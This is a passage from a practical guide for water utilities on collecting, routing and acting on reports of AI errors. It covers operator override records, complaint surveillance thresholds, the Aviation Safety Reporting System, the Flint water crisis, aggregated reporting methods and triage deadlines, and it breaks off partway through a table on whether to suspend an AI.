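Flint's crews recorded what they found at every dig, but the city took about a year to change its method. Operators and field crews are often the first to see an AI system's mistakes, so the utility needs to give them a quick way to report those mistakes to someone who can change the system.

### The override record

When an operator rejects a dose recommended by the AI, the utility should be able to find out later whether the rejection was correct. The example utility could keep a record like the one below, from a night when one analyser was reading high and the AI recommended reducing the chlorine.

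| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 3:10 a.m. | Control system |
| Model version | 4.2 | Control system |
| AI's proposal | Cut the chlorine setpoint from 1.0 to 0.8 mg/L | Control system |
| Operator's action | Kept 1.0 | Control system |
| Evidence | Main analyser 1.3 mg/L, second analyser 1.0, hand-held test 1.0 | Control system, except for the hand-held test |
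| Reason | "Main analyser jumped when the sample pump restarted" | Operator |
| Outcome | Technician found air in the sample line at 9:40 a.m. | Engineer, the next day |

The operator only has to enter a test result and one sentence. The override should take effect before the form opens, so that filling it in doesn't delay protecting the water.

The time each record takes matters because operators may have to make many of them. If operators overrode 12 of every 1,000 settings, the example utility would have about 24 records a week, which would take 12 minutes in total at 30 seconds each. NASA, the American space agency, estimates that each report to the aviation safety system it runs takes about 30 minutes, according to General Aviation News (2025). At 30 minutes each, the same 24 records would take 12 hours.

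An engineer needs the model version to tell whether a problem began with a software update, but it is easy to overlook. The utility should require the supplier's software to attach the version to every recommendation. It should also save the sensor readings the AI used, so the engineer can replay the decision.

The outcome field is the most likely to stay blank, because the outcome is known only after the operator has gone home. The engineer can choose from four outcomes: the AI was wrong, the operator was wrong, either dose would have been safe, or nobody can tell.

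A free-text reason is still necessary because a drop-down list only offers causes that its designer thought of. An operator may have noticed a smell, a change in the river's colour or an odd noise from a pump. Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* points out that filling a vacancy doesn't restore the judgement a utility lost. The aviation form, reproduced in NASA (2021), has tick boxes for conditions such as light and weather. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that the database keeps the reporter's own account alongside codes that expert analysts add. A utility could do the same, with operators writing or dictating a sentence and the engineer classifying it.

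Crews who work on paper don't need to retype their notes. In Victoria, Virginia, staff photograph handwritten water-quality logs, and a language model turns them into spreadsheets. *The Augmented Operator* (Dhanasekar, Meeker and Karmous-Edwards, 2026) reports that this saves time and causes fewer errors than retyping did. Someone should still check the figures against the photograph, since a misplaced decimal point could turn a chlorine reading of 0.5 into 5.

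### Where each report should go

Problems that can occur without an override include near misses (events that could have harmed someone but didn't), drift (the model growing less accurate as conditions change), and cases where a field crew finds something in the ground that contradicts the model.

| Report | Example | Who receives it | What the next shift needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | An operator rejects a cut in chlorine | Shift supervisor, then the engineer responsible for the AI | The current dose and the reason for it |
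| Near miss | A low dose reached the contact tank, but the operator closed the outlet in time | Shift supervisor immediately, then the water-quality manager | What happened and any new limits on the AI |
| Suspected drift | Doses have been slightly low every afternoon since the river warmed up | Engineer responsible for the AI | When to take extra hand-held tests |
| Crew finding | A main that the model ranked as sound is badly corroded | Asset team, and the control room if supply is at risk | The location of the weak main and any closed valves |

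Some events need two reports. For example, an override that stopped unsafe water from leaving the plant is also a near miss, so the water-quality manager should hear about it too. If the water may be unsafe now, the person who notices should phone the control room and fill in the form afterwards.

Drift is the hardest problem to report because there may be no single wrong dose, and operators may get used to adding a little chlorine in the afternoon. A report as short as "running low since the warm weather" can be enough to prompt the engineer to compare the AI's predictions with measured chlorine. If the average gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.10 milligrams per litre since installation, the operator's suspicion was right.

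Crews should report when the model was right as well as when it was wrong. Six contradictions in 40 digs would mean the model was wrong 15% of the time, but nobody can calculate an error rate from six reports without knowing the number of digs. Some findings are also more urgent than they look. If a crew finds a closed valve that the network map shows as open, the AI may be planning that night's pumping using the incorrect map.

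Open reports should appear on the handover screen, so that an operator who starts work at 6 a.m. sees a report sent to an engineer's inbox at 5. The incoming operator should acknowledge each report, and it should stay on the screen until a named person closes it. The outgoing operator should also talk through anything that affects the water now.

### Supervisor, internal team or outside body

Staff should always report urgent problems to their supervisor, who knows the plant and can act within minutes. But the supervisor may have chosen the AI or have to meet a target for chemical savings, and probably writes the operator's annual review. Some problems will therefore go unreported unless staff can take them to someone else.

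A confidential internal team can compare reports across shifts and call the reporter with questions. But reporters are easy to identify in small workplaces. With teams of four, like those at K-water's Hwaseong plant, the time of an event is enough to narrow the possible reporters to a few people. The internal team should remove times and locations before it shares a report with managers, unless the managers need those details to protect the public.

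An outside body is more independent and could notice that several utilities have had the same problem with one supplier's model, but it is slower and can't operate a utility's equipment. NASA (2016) describes its aviation reporting system as a complement to other kinds of reporting, and a utility should treat an outside body the same way. For example, a confidential report doesn't replace the notice that a utility must give its regulator when disinfection fails.

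### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a long-running example of an outside body, though it covers American aviation and isn't specific to AI. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces it to the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board, after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. Utilities that buy the same dosing software could easily end up with no way to warn each other about its problems.

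The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, agreed to fund a reporting system and asked NASA to run it, because NASA doesn't investigate or punish pilots. It opened in April 1976. Anyone can send a report, and the FAA offers an incentive to people who may have broken a rule. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their certificates if they meet four conditions:

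- they broke the rule inadvertently;
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years;
- they can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still formally find that a reporter broke the rule. To keep reports confidential, NASA's analysts remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original.

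A similar scheme for water would need the state to agree not to suspend an operator's certificate over an honest mistake, and the utility to agree not to discipline the operator for it. Existing law is narrower. The US Safe Drinking Water Act forbids employers to retaliate against workers who help to enforce it, but a worker has only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and the law doesn't excuse the worker's own errors. EU whistleblower law also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers.

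NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In 2023 it passed on a report that pilots and air traffic controllers had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction. Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge its taxiway markings after another alert said they were hard to see in bad weather, although they met the standards. NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight.

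These are good reasons to collect reports, but ASRS can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and NASA doesn't verify what people send in. ASRS is also too slow for an emergency, because its two analysts may take up to five working days to screen each report. In five working days, the example utility would supply at least 120,000 cubic metres of water.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. In aviation, monthly reports have grown from about 400 in the early days to more than 10,000, but flying has not become 25 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Mechanics sent 3% of the reports in February 2026 (260 of 8,846), but that doesn't mean maintenance causes 3% of the problems. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid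 when they are not. A utility would make the same mistake if it ranked its plants by the number of near misses reported, because the plant with the most reports may just have the staff most willing to report.

### Why people stop reporting

Managers can discourage reports without meaning to. If a monthly chart counts every override as a departure from the correct dose, operators will accept doses they doubt or change them without recording the change. The chart should use the outcomes the engineer enters later, and the utility should keep override counts out of individual appraisals. It can still discipline someone for deliberately endangering the water, just as the ASRS waiver excludes deliberate violations.

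Contractors are easy to leave out of a reporting system. They may dig up the mains and service the analysers but have no login, and a crew paid by the job loses money by stopping to report. A phone number on every work order would let them report without a login. The contract should also provide pay for time spent reporting and forbid the contractor from punishing anyone who reports a problem.

Frequent alarms can overwhelm operators who must write a note for each one. An analyser with the 1% error rate assumed earlier gives about three false alarms a day, so 20 such analysers would give nearly 60. At two minutes a note, an operator would spend almost two hours a day writing them. The control system can log the alarms and group repeats automatically, so that a note is needed only when someone took action. Reviewers should also look at busy periods with no reports, because operators have the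 least time to write when many things are going wrong.

Operators' fear of losing their jobs is harder to fix because it may be justified. *The future of Operations* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the wastewater plant in Murfreesboro, Tennessee, cut its operations staff by 67% in five years. The abstract is about automation in general, not only AI. Still, an operator who has heard of such cuts may hesitate to explain an override if the explanation could help train a replacement. Dhanasekar and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–50% of the utility workforce will retire within a decade. A utility that expects many retirements could promise in writing to reduce staff only as people retire.

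Charlotte Water, in North Carolina, has tried to address such worries with what Water Online calls an "employee-involved AI framework". *WEFTEC 2026* (Westerling, 2026) reports that the utility's director, Angela Charles, described employees' concerns about AI at the WEFTEC water conference in September 2026. The framework's name alone isn't evidence that staff can report faults safely, because involvement can mean anything from helping to choose a system to attending a briefing after the purchase. Other utilities should ask Charlotte Water whether night-shift operators and contractors took part, and what changed because of their objections.

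*From Data Chaos to AI Readiness* reports that staff at DC Water, in Washington, also helped shape their utility's plan for AI, and that the project identified more than 40 existing AI and data initiatives in four months. Such a list helps with problem reporting because the utility can name a person to receive complaints about each system. The Water Environment Federation concludes that utilities should present AI as an aid to professional judgement, not a replacement for it. Staff will believe this only if the utility's hiring plans are consistent with it.

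### When overrides fall from 12 to 2 per 1,000

Suppose operators at the example utility review every recommendation, and over six months their overrides fall from 12 to 2 per 1,000. That is a fall from about 24 a week to 4, which is too large to put down to chance. The supplier may say that the AI has improved, but there are at least four other explanations, and the utility can check each of them:

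| Explanation | What the utility would find |
|---|---|
| The AI has improved | The current model, given the data from six months ago, no longer proposes most of the doses that operators rejected |
| The river has become easier to treat | Given the same old data, the current model still proposes those doses |
| Operators have learned which unusual doses are safe | They catch as many seeded faults as before and wrongly flag fewer safe settings |
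| Operators have stopped checking | They catch fewer seeded faults |
| Operators have stopped recording | The SCADA log contains more manual dose changes than there are override records |

The seeded-fault test is the most important check. If operators caught 24 of 30 faults at the start and 12 of 30 six months later, they would almost certainly have become less vigilant, because the 95% interval for the share of faults caught would now be 25% to 58%, entirely below the earlier interval. A fall from 24 to 20 would be weaker evidence of a decline.

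A steady catch rate would make the fall in overrides much less worrying. If only 1 setting in 1,000 is unsafe, at least 11 of the original 12 overrides were unnecessary, and operators may have been right to stop making them. More than one explanation can also be true. For example, the model may have improved in spring and operators may have relaxed as a result. Until the utility has done these checks, it shouldn't treat a low override rate as a reason to let the AI set a wider range of doses.

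## How customers and communities report problems

Operators can compare an AI's proposal with a chlorine reading, but customers see only symptoms such as brown water, a weak shower or a bill three times the usual size. Few of them know that the utility uses AI, and they can't tell whether software, a burst main or a corroded pipe caused the problem. A form for reporting "AI errors" would collect almost nothing. The utility has to work out whether an AI system caused the symptom.

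### From a symptom to a system

To make that connection, the utility needs to know when and where the problem began, and staff must be able to search the AI's decisions by time and place. Suppose a tenant calls the example utility at 6 p.m. to say her water has smelled like a swimming pool since 5. Water reaches her street about five hours after dosing, give or take an hour, so the plant dosed that water between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. The AI made 24 settings in those two hours. If the log shows that it raised the dose at 11:40, an engineer can find a likely cause within minutes, without the tenant needing any technical knowledge.

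| What the customer notices | What to ask | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Smell or taste of chlorine | When did it start? | Dose settings and overrides from the hours when the plant treated that water |
| Brown water | Is it the hot tap, the cold tap or both? | Nearby pump starts, valve movements, flushing and burst mains |
| Low pressure | Do the neighbours have it too? | The AI's pumping schedule, closed valves, leaks that the AI ranked low |
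| A very high bill | What does the meter read now? | The meter reading, and the version and result of the model that checks bills |
| A disconnection warning | What is the reference number on the letter? | The score, the data behind it and the name of whoever approved it |

A call to report a problem should start with the address of the problem, because many tenants cannot get past a phone menu that requires an account number. A household with a wrong bill or a disconnection also needs a person to reconsider the decision, which is a separate process from finding the fault.

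### Complaint surveillance step by step

Complaint surveillance is routine statistical monitoring of customer contacts for unusual clusters that may signal a fault or contamination. One customer who reports a musty smell may have a problem with their own plumbing, but five on neighbouring streets in one afternoon probably share a cause. EPA's *Designing Customer Complaint Surveillance For Water Quality Surveillance and Response Systems* (2017) explains how to build such a system, which doesn't require AI:

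1. **Collect every contact in one place.** This includes calls, emails, texts, social media posts, field crews' notes and calls to the city's general helpline. If complaints sit in separate inboxes, each inbox can look normal when the total is not.
2. **Sort the contacts into categories.** The categories should use customers' own words, such as "brown water" instead of "turbidity". The most serious categories get the lowest thresholds.
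3. **Map them.** Postcodes are adequate, but pressure zones are better because homes in the same zone share the same water.
4. **Work out the baseline.** Past records show how many complaints are normal, including differences between weekdays and weekends.
5. **Set a threshold.** The system raises an alert when the number of complaints in a rolling window, typically one to seven days, goes above a set level. EPA offers two software tools that replay old complaints to show how many alerts a threshold would have produced.
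6. **Investigate every alert.** Staff check whether the complaints are similar and close together, then look for burst mains, flushing, changes at the plant and unusual water-quality readings. If they find no ordinary explanation for a cluster, they treat it as possible contamination and start the utility's emergency response.

EPA recommends software that checks for clusters of complaints at least every 15 minutes. A utility that can't afford this can review its calls daily and mark them with pins on a map. Utilities have logged complaints in books and plotted them on maps for more than a century.

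The usual causes of a genuine alert include changes in pumping, valve positions and treatment, and an AI can now make all three. Investigators should therefore check the AI's decision log and any recent software update before they close an alert.

### Results from Cincinnati

The most detailed results come from Greater Cincinnati Water Works, which EPA studied from January 2008 to June 2010. Its alert system used simple counting rules, not AI. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) reports two valid alerts in that time, 0.38% of the total, which implies more than 500 false ones. Many of the false alerts came early, when the utility had set low thresholds so that staff could practise. Once it raised the thresholds, false alerts settled at five to seven a month or fewer.

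EPA's later guidance recommends 95% confidence that an alert relates to a real incident, and Cincinnati fell far short of that. But staff typically needed only 5 to 10 minutes to rule out contamination, so even seven false alerts a month would have taken little more than an hour.

One of the valid alerts is relevant to automated dosing because customers noticed a change that an alarm set at the legal limit would have missed. On 28 August 2008, two customers complained of a strong chlorine taste, and the investigator found that chlorine in the treated water was "somewhat higher" than usual but still within the acceptable range. The other valid alert came from two households on one street with cloudy, bad-tasting water, which the investigator traced to nearby work on the network.

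No contamination occurred during the study, so EPA simulated it. Complaint surveillance detected all 564 simulated incidents involving contaminants that people could taste, smell or see, and in 97% of them it raised the alarm before any other part of the warning system. In half of the incidents, no more than 81 people had been exposed by the time of the first alert. These results are promising but depend on assumptions about how readily people call. They also cover only 6 of the 17 contaminants in the wider study, because customers can't detect the other 11. Customers can't taste a shortage of chlorine either.

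Counting complaints earlier also reduced exposure in the simulation. The utility could count a complaint when the caller chose "water quality" from the phone menu, or wait until a chemist had spoken to the caller and created a work order. When it waited, the median number of people exposed before an alert rose from 81 to 171.

Philadelphia Water Department (2017) describes a similar system, built with an EPA grant, that combines call counts, complaint categories and maps. San Francisco's utility ran a media campaign encouraging people to report water problems to the city's 311 helpline, and EPA says the campaign increased awareness and improved detection. Such a campaign also raises the normal number of complaints, so the utility has to recalculate its thresholds afterwards.

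### A threshold for the example utility

Suppose the example utility receives an average of two water-quality complaints a day. If they arrive independently and the average stays the same, the Poisson model gives the chance of exactly k complaints in a day:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

Adding up the chances at and above each threshold gives the number of false alerts:

| Alert when the day's complaints reach | Chance on an ordinary day | False alerts a year |
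|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 19 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 7 | 0.45% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 0.4 |

A threshold of 6 would produce six false alerts a year. At Cincinnati's 10 minutes each, these would take only an hour in total, so the utility could easily handle them, even though a threshold of 7 would produce fewer.

Dividing the city into zones works better still for a local fault. With 10 equal zones, each receives an average of 0.2 complaints a day. An alert triggered by four complaints in one zone in a day would produce a false alarm only about once every five years across all 10 zones.

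If a fault in one zone prompts four households to call, the zone alert will sound. A citywide alert set at seven calls would sound only if at least three other people complained that day, which happens on about one day in three. The zone alert is also faster. If the calls come in every 20 minutes, the fourth arrives one hour after the first, and the seventh arrives two hours after the first. The utility should also keep the citywide alert, because a dosing error at the plant might produce one call from each of seven zones, which would not set off any zone alert.

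These calculations depend on assumptions that often fail:

- **Complaints may not be independent.** One post in a neighbourhood group can prompt ten people to call about the same glass of cloudy water, and one worried customer may call four times. Staff can merge repeat calls from one address, but they shouldn't dismiss the ten callers, who may all have a real problem.
- **The baseline may not be steady.** If the average is one complaint a day for half the year and three for the other half, it is still two overall. But a threshold of 7 now gives about six false alerts a year instead of 1.7, nearly all in the busy half. Each season needs its own threshold.
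- **The window may not be a calendar day.** The table counts from midnight to midnight, so a cluster that straddles midnight can escape. A rolling 24-hour window would catch it but gives more chances for a false alert. Each new complaint sets one off if exactly six others arrived in the previous 24 hours, which happens 2 × 365 × 0.012 ≈ 9 times a year. The zone alerts rise from 0.2 to about 0.8 a year, which is still very few.

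### When automated call handling misfiles a report

A threshold counts only the complaints that reach the right category, so an AI system that misfiles calls or messages can hide a cluster. Suppose four households in one zone report a strange taste and the AI correctly files 90% of such reports. The chance that it files all four correctly is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

A sorting system that is 90% accurate would therefore hide about a third of four-call clusters, and one that is 70% accurate would hide about three-quarters. These figures assume that the mistakes are unrelated, but four neighbours might all use the same unfamiliar word for the taste, and the AI could misfile every report.

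The utility may be able to detect the misfiling from its own totals. If the AI misfiled 30% of water-quality complaints, the example utility would count about 42 in a month instead of 60. Without misfiling, a count that low would occur in only about 1% of months. A manager who sees complaints fall after the AI is introduced may think the water has improved, so someone should read a random sample of the contacts filed as "general enquiry" before drawing that conclusion.

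Misfiling a single urgent report can be worse than missing a cluster. A smell of gas, a fallen power line or a household that has become ill after drinking the water can't wait for a statistical test. The phone line should offer an emergency option before any automated conversation begins, and callers should be able to reach a person at any time. In Cincinnati, a dispatcher on duty 24 hours a day took emergency calls outside business hours.

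The software should also be able to give one contact two categories. A customer who writes, "My bill is too high and the water tastes of metal," has reported two problems, and a system that assigns only one category may record the billing complaint and miss the one about the water.

Utilities can test call handling with seeded reports, just as they test operators with seeded faults. Staff or contractors would call in different languages and accents and describe urgent problems in everyday words. If the system handled all 100 test calls correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, so a small test can't show that the system is safe enough to answer gas emergencies alone.

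### Who doesn't report

Cincinnati estimated that its complaint surveillance covered about 96% of customers because that many had a telephone. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them would call about a problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of existing reporting systems that found different groups reported different problems at different rates.

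Such a gap in reporting rates can leave a fault undetected. Suppose the same water fault affects 100 homes in each of two zones, and each home has an 8% chance of calling in the first zone and a 2% chance in the second. If four complaints trigger an alert, the chance of detecting the fault is about 96% in the first zone and 14% in the second.

If the quieter zone also has a lower baseline, such as one complaint every 20 days, the utility can set a lower threshold there. An alert at two complaints would raise the chance of detection from 14% to about 60% and produce a false alert only about once every two years.

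A low baseline could also mean that the water is good. To find out, the utility could visit 50 affected homes in each zone after a known event, such as a burst main that turned the water brown, and ask residents whether they noticed the problem and whether they reported it. It should also take as many water samples in neighbourhoods that rarely complain as in those that complain often.

No single channel reaches everyone. The speeds below are estimates, and each depends on someone reading the reports:

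| Channel | How soon the utility could know | Who it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Minutes | People who don't speak the language of the menu or can't wait on hold |
| Text message | Minutes | People who don't know the number or find writing difficult |
| App or web form | Minutes to a day | People without a smartphone, and tenants if it requires an account |
| Clinics | Days to weeks | People who don't see a doctor or whose illness nobody tests |
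| Community groups | Hours to weeks | People with no connection to the group |

Phone calls are best for urgent problems because the person who answers can ask questions. Reports from clinics come much later. Giardia, for example, usually takes a week or more to cause symptoms, and then a doctor has to order a test. But illness may be the first sign of microbes that nobody can taste, so the utility should arrange for the health department to tell it about unusual numbers of stomach infections. Pharmacies may notice an outbreak before clinics do, because sales of diarrhoea medicine rise.

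Each group the utility misses needs a different solution. Tenants need notices in the building, not just bill inserts. People who don't speak the local language need an interpreter on the phone and a form in their own language. EPA advises utilities to run publicity in the area's main languages, but this only helps if someone can understand the calls that follow.

People who have stopped trusting the utility are the hardest to reach, since better publicity won't persuade someone whose last three complaints went unanswered. They may still talk to a church, a tenants' association or a community health worker. The utility can give these intermediaries a named contact and tell them what it found each time they pass on a report. It should also let people report problems without giving their name, although it will still need a location.

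### Aggregated individual reporting

Complaint surveillance means watching for an unusual number of reports. Aggregated individual reporting can also reveal whether one group reports a problem more often than its size would explain. This is useful when, for example, a billing model makes more mistakes with rented homes than with others but never causes a sudden rush of complaints.

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a design in which people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an organisation combines the reports over time, and a pattern that meets a set condition leads to action. That organisation can be the system's developer, one of the developer's customers, such as a utility, or an outsider, such as a regulator or consumer group. The developer can fix the system but may ignore the results, while an outsider is more independent but can't change the software and may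 run out of money.

The proposal differs from ordinary complaint handling, in which a utility might refund each wrong bill without noticing that most went to tenants. It also differs from public databases of AI incidents, which mainly collect news events rather than many people's experiences with one system.

The statistical method comes from a companion paper by some of the same researchers, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. If 30% of the example utility's households rent their homes but 55% of the reports of wrong bills come from tenants, tenants may receive more wrong bills or may be more likely to report them. The utility therefore has to assume a limit on the difference in reporting, for example that tenants are at most 25% more likely than average to report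 a wrong bill.

The test runs after every report. If the utility monitors 10 groups and accepts a 10% chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them, it flags tenants after n reports if the number from tenants reaches:

1.25 × 0.3 × n + ½ × √(2.07 × n × ln(100 × (2 + log₂ n)²))

The first part is the number of reports expected if tenants received no more wrong bills than average but were 25% more likely to report them. The second part is a margin for chance that also accounts for repeated checks of 10 groups.

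| Total reports | From tenants (55%) | Number needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 66 | 69 | Not enough evidence |
| 240 | 132 | 124 | Tenants probably receive more wrong bills |

Dai, Gradu and colleagues demonstrated the approach by replaying American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version of the test. Formal studies confirmed only later that young men were at the highest risk. The test also identified groups known to have experienced discrimination in mortgage decisions.

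The replay shows that the method can find a pattern quickly, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis as a side effect. They suggest that case reports from early 2021 could have led an administrator to look for it at the time. A utility would also have to choose which problems and groups to track before knowing which ones would matter.

The biggest weakness is that the reports alone can't show how readily each group reports problems. If tenants received twice as many wrong bills as average but were half as likely to report them, they would make up 30% of the reports, the same as their share of households, and the test would not flag a problem. A flag is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one doesn't show that the system treats everyone equally.

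Some people may also send false reports to manipulate the result, and others may not know they can report. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that only real use will show how serious they are. As of June 2025, they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A utility could start with a spreadsheet of billing complaints, sorted by neighbourhood and by whether the household rents. It should check any suspicious pattern against a random sample of bills, which doesn't depend on who complains.

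### Two practical standards

NIST's voluntary AI risk framework recommends, in MEASURE 3.3, that organisations set up ways for users and affected communities to "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and that they use this feedback when evaluating the system. A utility that answers every complaint but judges its billing model only by the supplier's accuracy figures has not followed the recommendation. MEASURE 3.3 doesn't specify a form, a deadline or a number of complaints that should lead to action.

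The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible use of AI, covers feedback from state employees and the public on custom-built or configured systems. On the minimum form, users choose thumbs up or thumbs down. Those who choose thumbs down then pick a category (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other) and can add a description, a screenshot and an email address. The person responsible for the system, or a delegate, must review the feedback regularly and rate problems by severity.

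Before continuing to use the system, its owner should be able to show that if someone reports a wrong or misleading answer, "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system." As evidence, a regulator could ask a utility for the name of the person who read last week's reports and an example of a change that resulted from them.

The State of Oregon also requires that users of higher-risk AI be able to escalate a problem to a person, and it is still developing further requirements for these systems. Oregon's basic form suits a chatbot, whose users can see the answer they are rating, but not an AI that sets chlorine doses, because the people who drink the water never see its output. Instead of giving a thumbs down, they might complain that the water tastes wrong. The example utility could use Oregon's form for its chatbot and complaint surveillance for the plant, with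 the same manager reviewing both every week.

### Residents' complaints in Flint, 2014–2015

Residents of Flint reported the problem with their water, but officials repeatedly explained it away, so better reporting channels wouldn't have been enough. The case didn't involve AI. Within weeks of the switch to river water on 25 April 2014, residents were complaining about its colour and smell and about skin rashes. In August and September, the city told people to boil their water after finding bacteria. In October, General Motors stopped using the water at its Flint engine plant because it was corroding parts.

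In January 2015 the city of Flint, Michigan, notified residents that their water had exceeded the federal limit for trihalomethanes, a group of chlorination by-products. Residents brought bottles of discoloured water to public meetings that month. In February, a test at the home of LeeAnne Walters, who had complained repeatedly, found 104 micrograms of lead per litre, nearly seven times the federal action level of 15. Officials suggested that her own plumbing was the source, but Miguel Del Toral, an EPA expert, found that her pipes were plastic.

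Del Toral warned in a memo on 24 June that Flint was not treating its water to control corrosion. On 13 July a spokesman for Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality said that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could "relax". In September, researchers at Virginia Tech reported widespread lead in the water, and the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha showed that more children had high levels of lead in their blood than before the switch. The city returned to Detroit's water supply on 16 October 2015, almost 18 months after residents started complaining.

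The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, appointed by Michigan's governor, wrote on 29 December 2015 that the department had often responded to public concerns with "aggressive dismissal, belittlement, and attempts to discredit" the people who raised them. Its final report, in March 2016, gave the department primary responsibility for the contamination. EPA's Inspector General concluded in October 2016 that the agency's regional office had had enough information and authority to issue an emergency order as early as June 2015, but EPA didn't issue one until 21 January 2016.

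Complaint surveillance could have shown that complaints about brown and smelly water rose after Flint switched to river water, but it couldn't have detected lead, which people can't see or taste. An investigator would have had to ask what else the river water was doing to the pipes. The usual procedure also lets staff close an alert once they find an ordinary explanation, and in Flint officials could always find one. A safer rule would have staff test the explanation with a sample from the customer's tap and reopen the case if complaints continue after the supposed cause has gone.

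Regular updates to the baseline can also make a long-running problem look normal. If complaints at the example utility rose from two a day to six and stayed there for a year, recalculating the threshold from that year's data would raise it from 7 to about 14, and the alerts would stop even though the water was no better. After changing its water source or introducing a new AI system, the utility should keep comparing complaints with the level before the change until it has explained any increase.

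## Acting on a report: triage, suspension, repair and public warning

Officials in Flint received complaints about the water and still let people drink it. A utility is less likely to do the same if its staff know in advance what to do with a report, who decides and how long they have. The same steps apply whether the report comes from an operator, a digging crew or a customer.

### From receipt to closure

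1. **Acknowledge the report.** The reporter gets a reference number and the name of the person handling it. An automatic reply is enough for a clumsy chatbot answer but not for a smell of gas.
2. **Grade it by the harm that could follow.** The Environment Agency's *Incidents and their classification*, written for pollution in England, covers potential as well as actual impacts. If staff wait for visible harm before treating a report as urgent, they will be late.
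3. **Protect people.** Staff do this before they know the cause. They may suspend the AI, hold water back, stop a disconnection or warn the public.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff save the model version, the sensor readings and the logs, and keep water samples cold. The supplier doesn't install a fix until someone has made these copies.
5. **Find the cause.** An engineer replays the AI's decisions while a technician checks the sensors, pumps and valves.
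6. **Correct it.** The correction may be to a map or a sample pipe instead of the model.
7. **Tell those affected what happened.** This includes the person who reported it.
8. **Check that the correction worked.** Someone other than the person who made it takes the measurements, and then the utility closes the report.

The last step is easy to neglect, especially when staff have to keep repeating the remedy. The Drinking Water Inspectorate (2026) assessed a coagulation failure at the Pembury treatment works, near Tunbridge Wells in England, where staff set the coagulant dose by hand. An enforcement notice already required the company to run regular jar tests, in which staff try different doses on small samples of raw water. The company missed the test due in October 2025, when the raw water was similar to the water in the later failure, so nobody had optimised the dose since July.

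### Who decides, and by when

The example utility could use three grades. All the times in this table are suggestions.

| Grade | Examples | Who decides | A person replies within | Protection starts within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent: someone could be seriously hurt within a day | Low chlorine leaving the plant; a smell of gas; a fallen power line | Operator on shift | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
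| Serious: harm would build up over days or weeks | Doses drifting low; AI misfiling complaints about water | Manager responsible for that service | 1 hour | The same day |
| Routine: little harm expected | A confusing chatbot answer; one dig that contradicts the pipe ranking | Engineer or team leader responsible for the system | 1 working day | 10 working days |

Staff who are unsure between two grades should choose the higher one, because they can lower it later. Each decision also needs a named role responsible for it. Anglian Water's *Pollution Incidents Handling, Assessing and Self Reporting* (2023) gives numbered steps to each role. For example, when someone reports a burst main, the operational control manager must estimate how much water it is losing.

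American law sets its own deadlines for drinking water, and these apply whatever grade the utility has chosen:

| What the utility must do | Latest time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the public of an acute health risk, and consult the state | 24 hours after learning of it | Federal law |
| Tell the state that chlorine entering the network fell below 0.2 mg/L | End of the next business day | Federal law |
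| Notify customers of most treatment failures without an acute risk | 30 days after learning of it | Federal law |
| Send the state a copy of the notice and certify that it went out properly | 10 days after completing the notice | Federal law |
| Tell the reporter what the utility found | 5 working days after finding the cause | Suggestion |

Acute risks include E. coli above the legal limit, an outbreak of waterborne disease, and an emergency such as the failure of a key treatment process. The state can add situations that could seriously harm people after brief exposure. When the example utility's chlorine fell to 0.5 milligrams per litre, it failed the CT requirement but stayed above 0.2, so the operator couldn't tell from the reading alone how quickly the utility had to notify the public. In a case like that, the operator should phone the state at once.

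### Suspend on suspicion, or wait?

A manager who waits for proof may leave a faulty AI dosing the water for a day, while one who acts on every suspicion may keep switching off a system that works. The better choice depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong, how likely the fallback is to be wrong, and how soon staff would notice either error:

expected poorly treated water = chance of a wrong dose × hours until staff catch it × 1,000 cubic metres

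Suppose a report gives a 10% chance that the AI is dosing wrongly. A laboratory result takes 24 hours and a hand-held test takes 15 minutes. A tested fallback has failed in 1 of 20 drills, and staff check the chlorine within an hour of every changeover. An untested fallback has an even chance of going wrong, and staff would need six hours to fix the problem.

| Choice | Chance of a wrong dose | Hours until staff catch it | Expected poorly treated water |
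|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI on and wait for the laboratory | 10% | 24 | 2,400 m³ |
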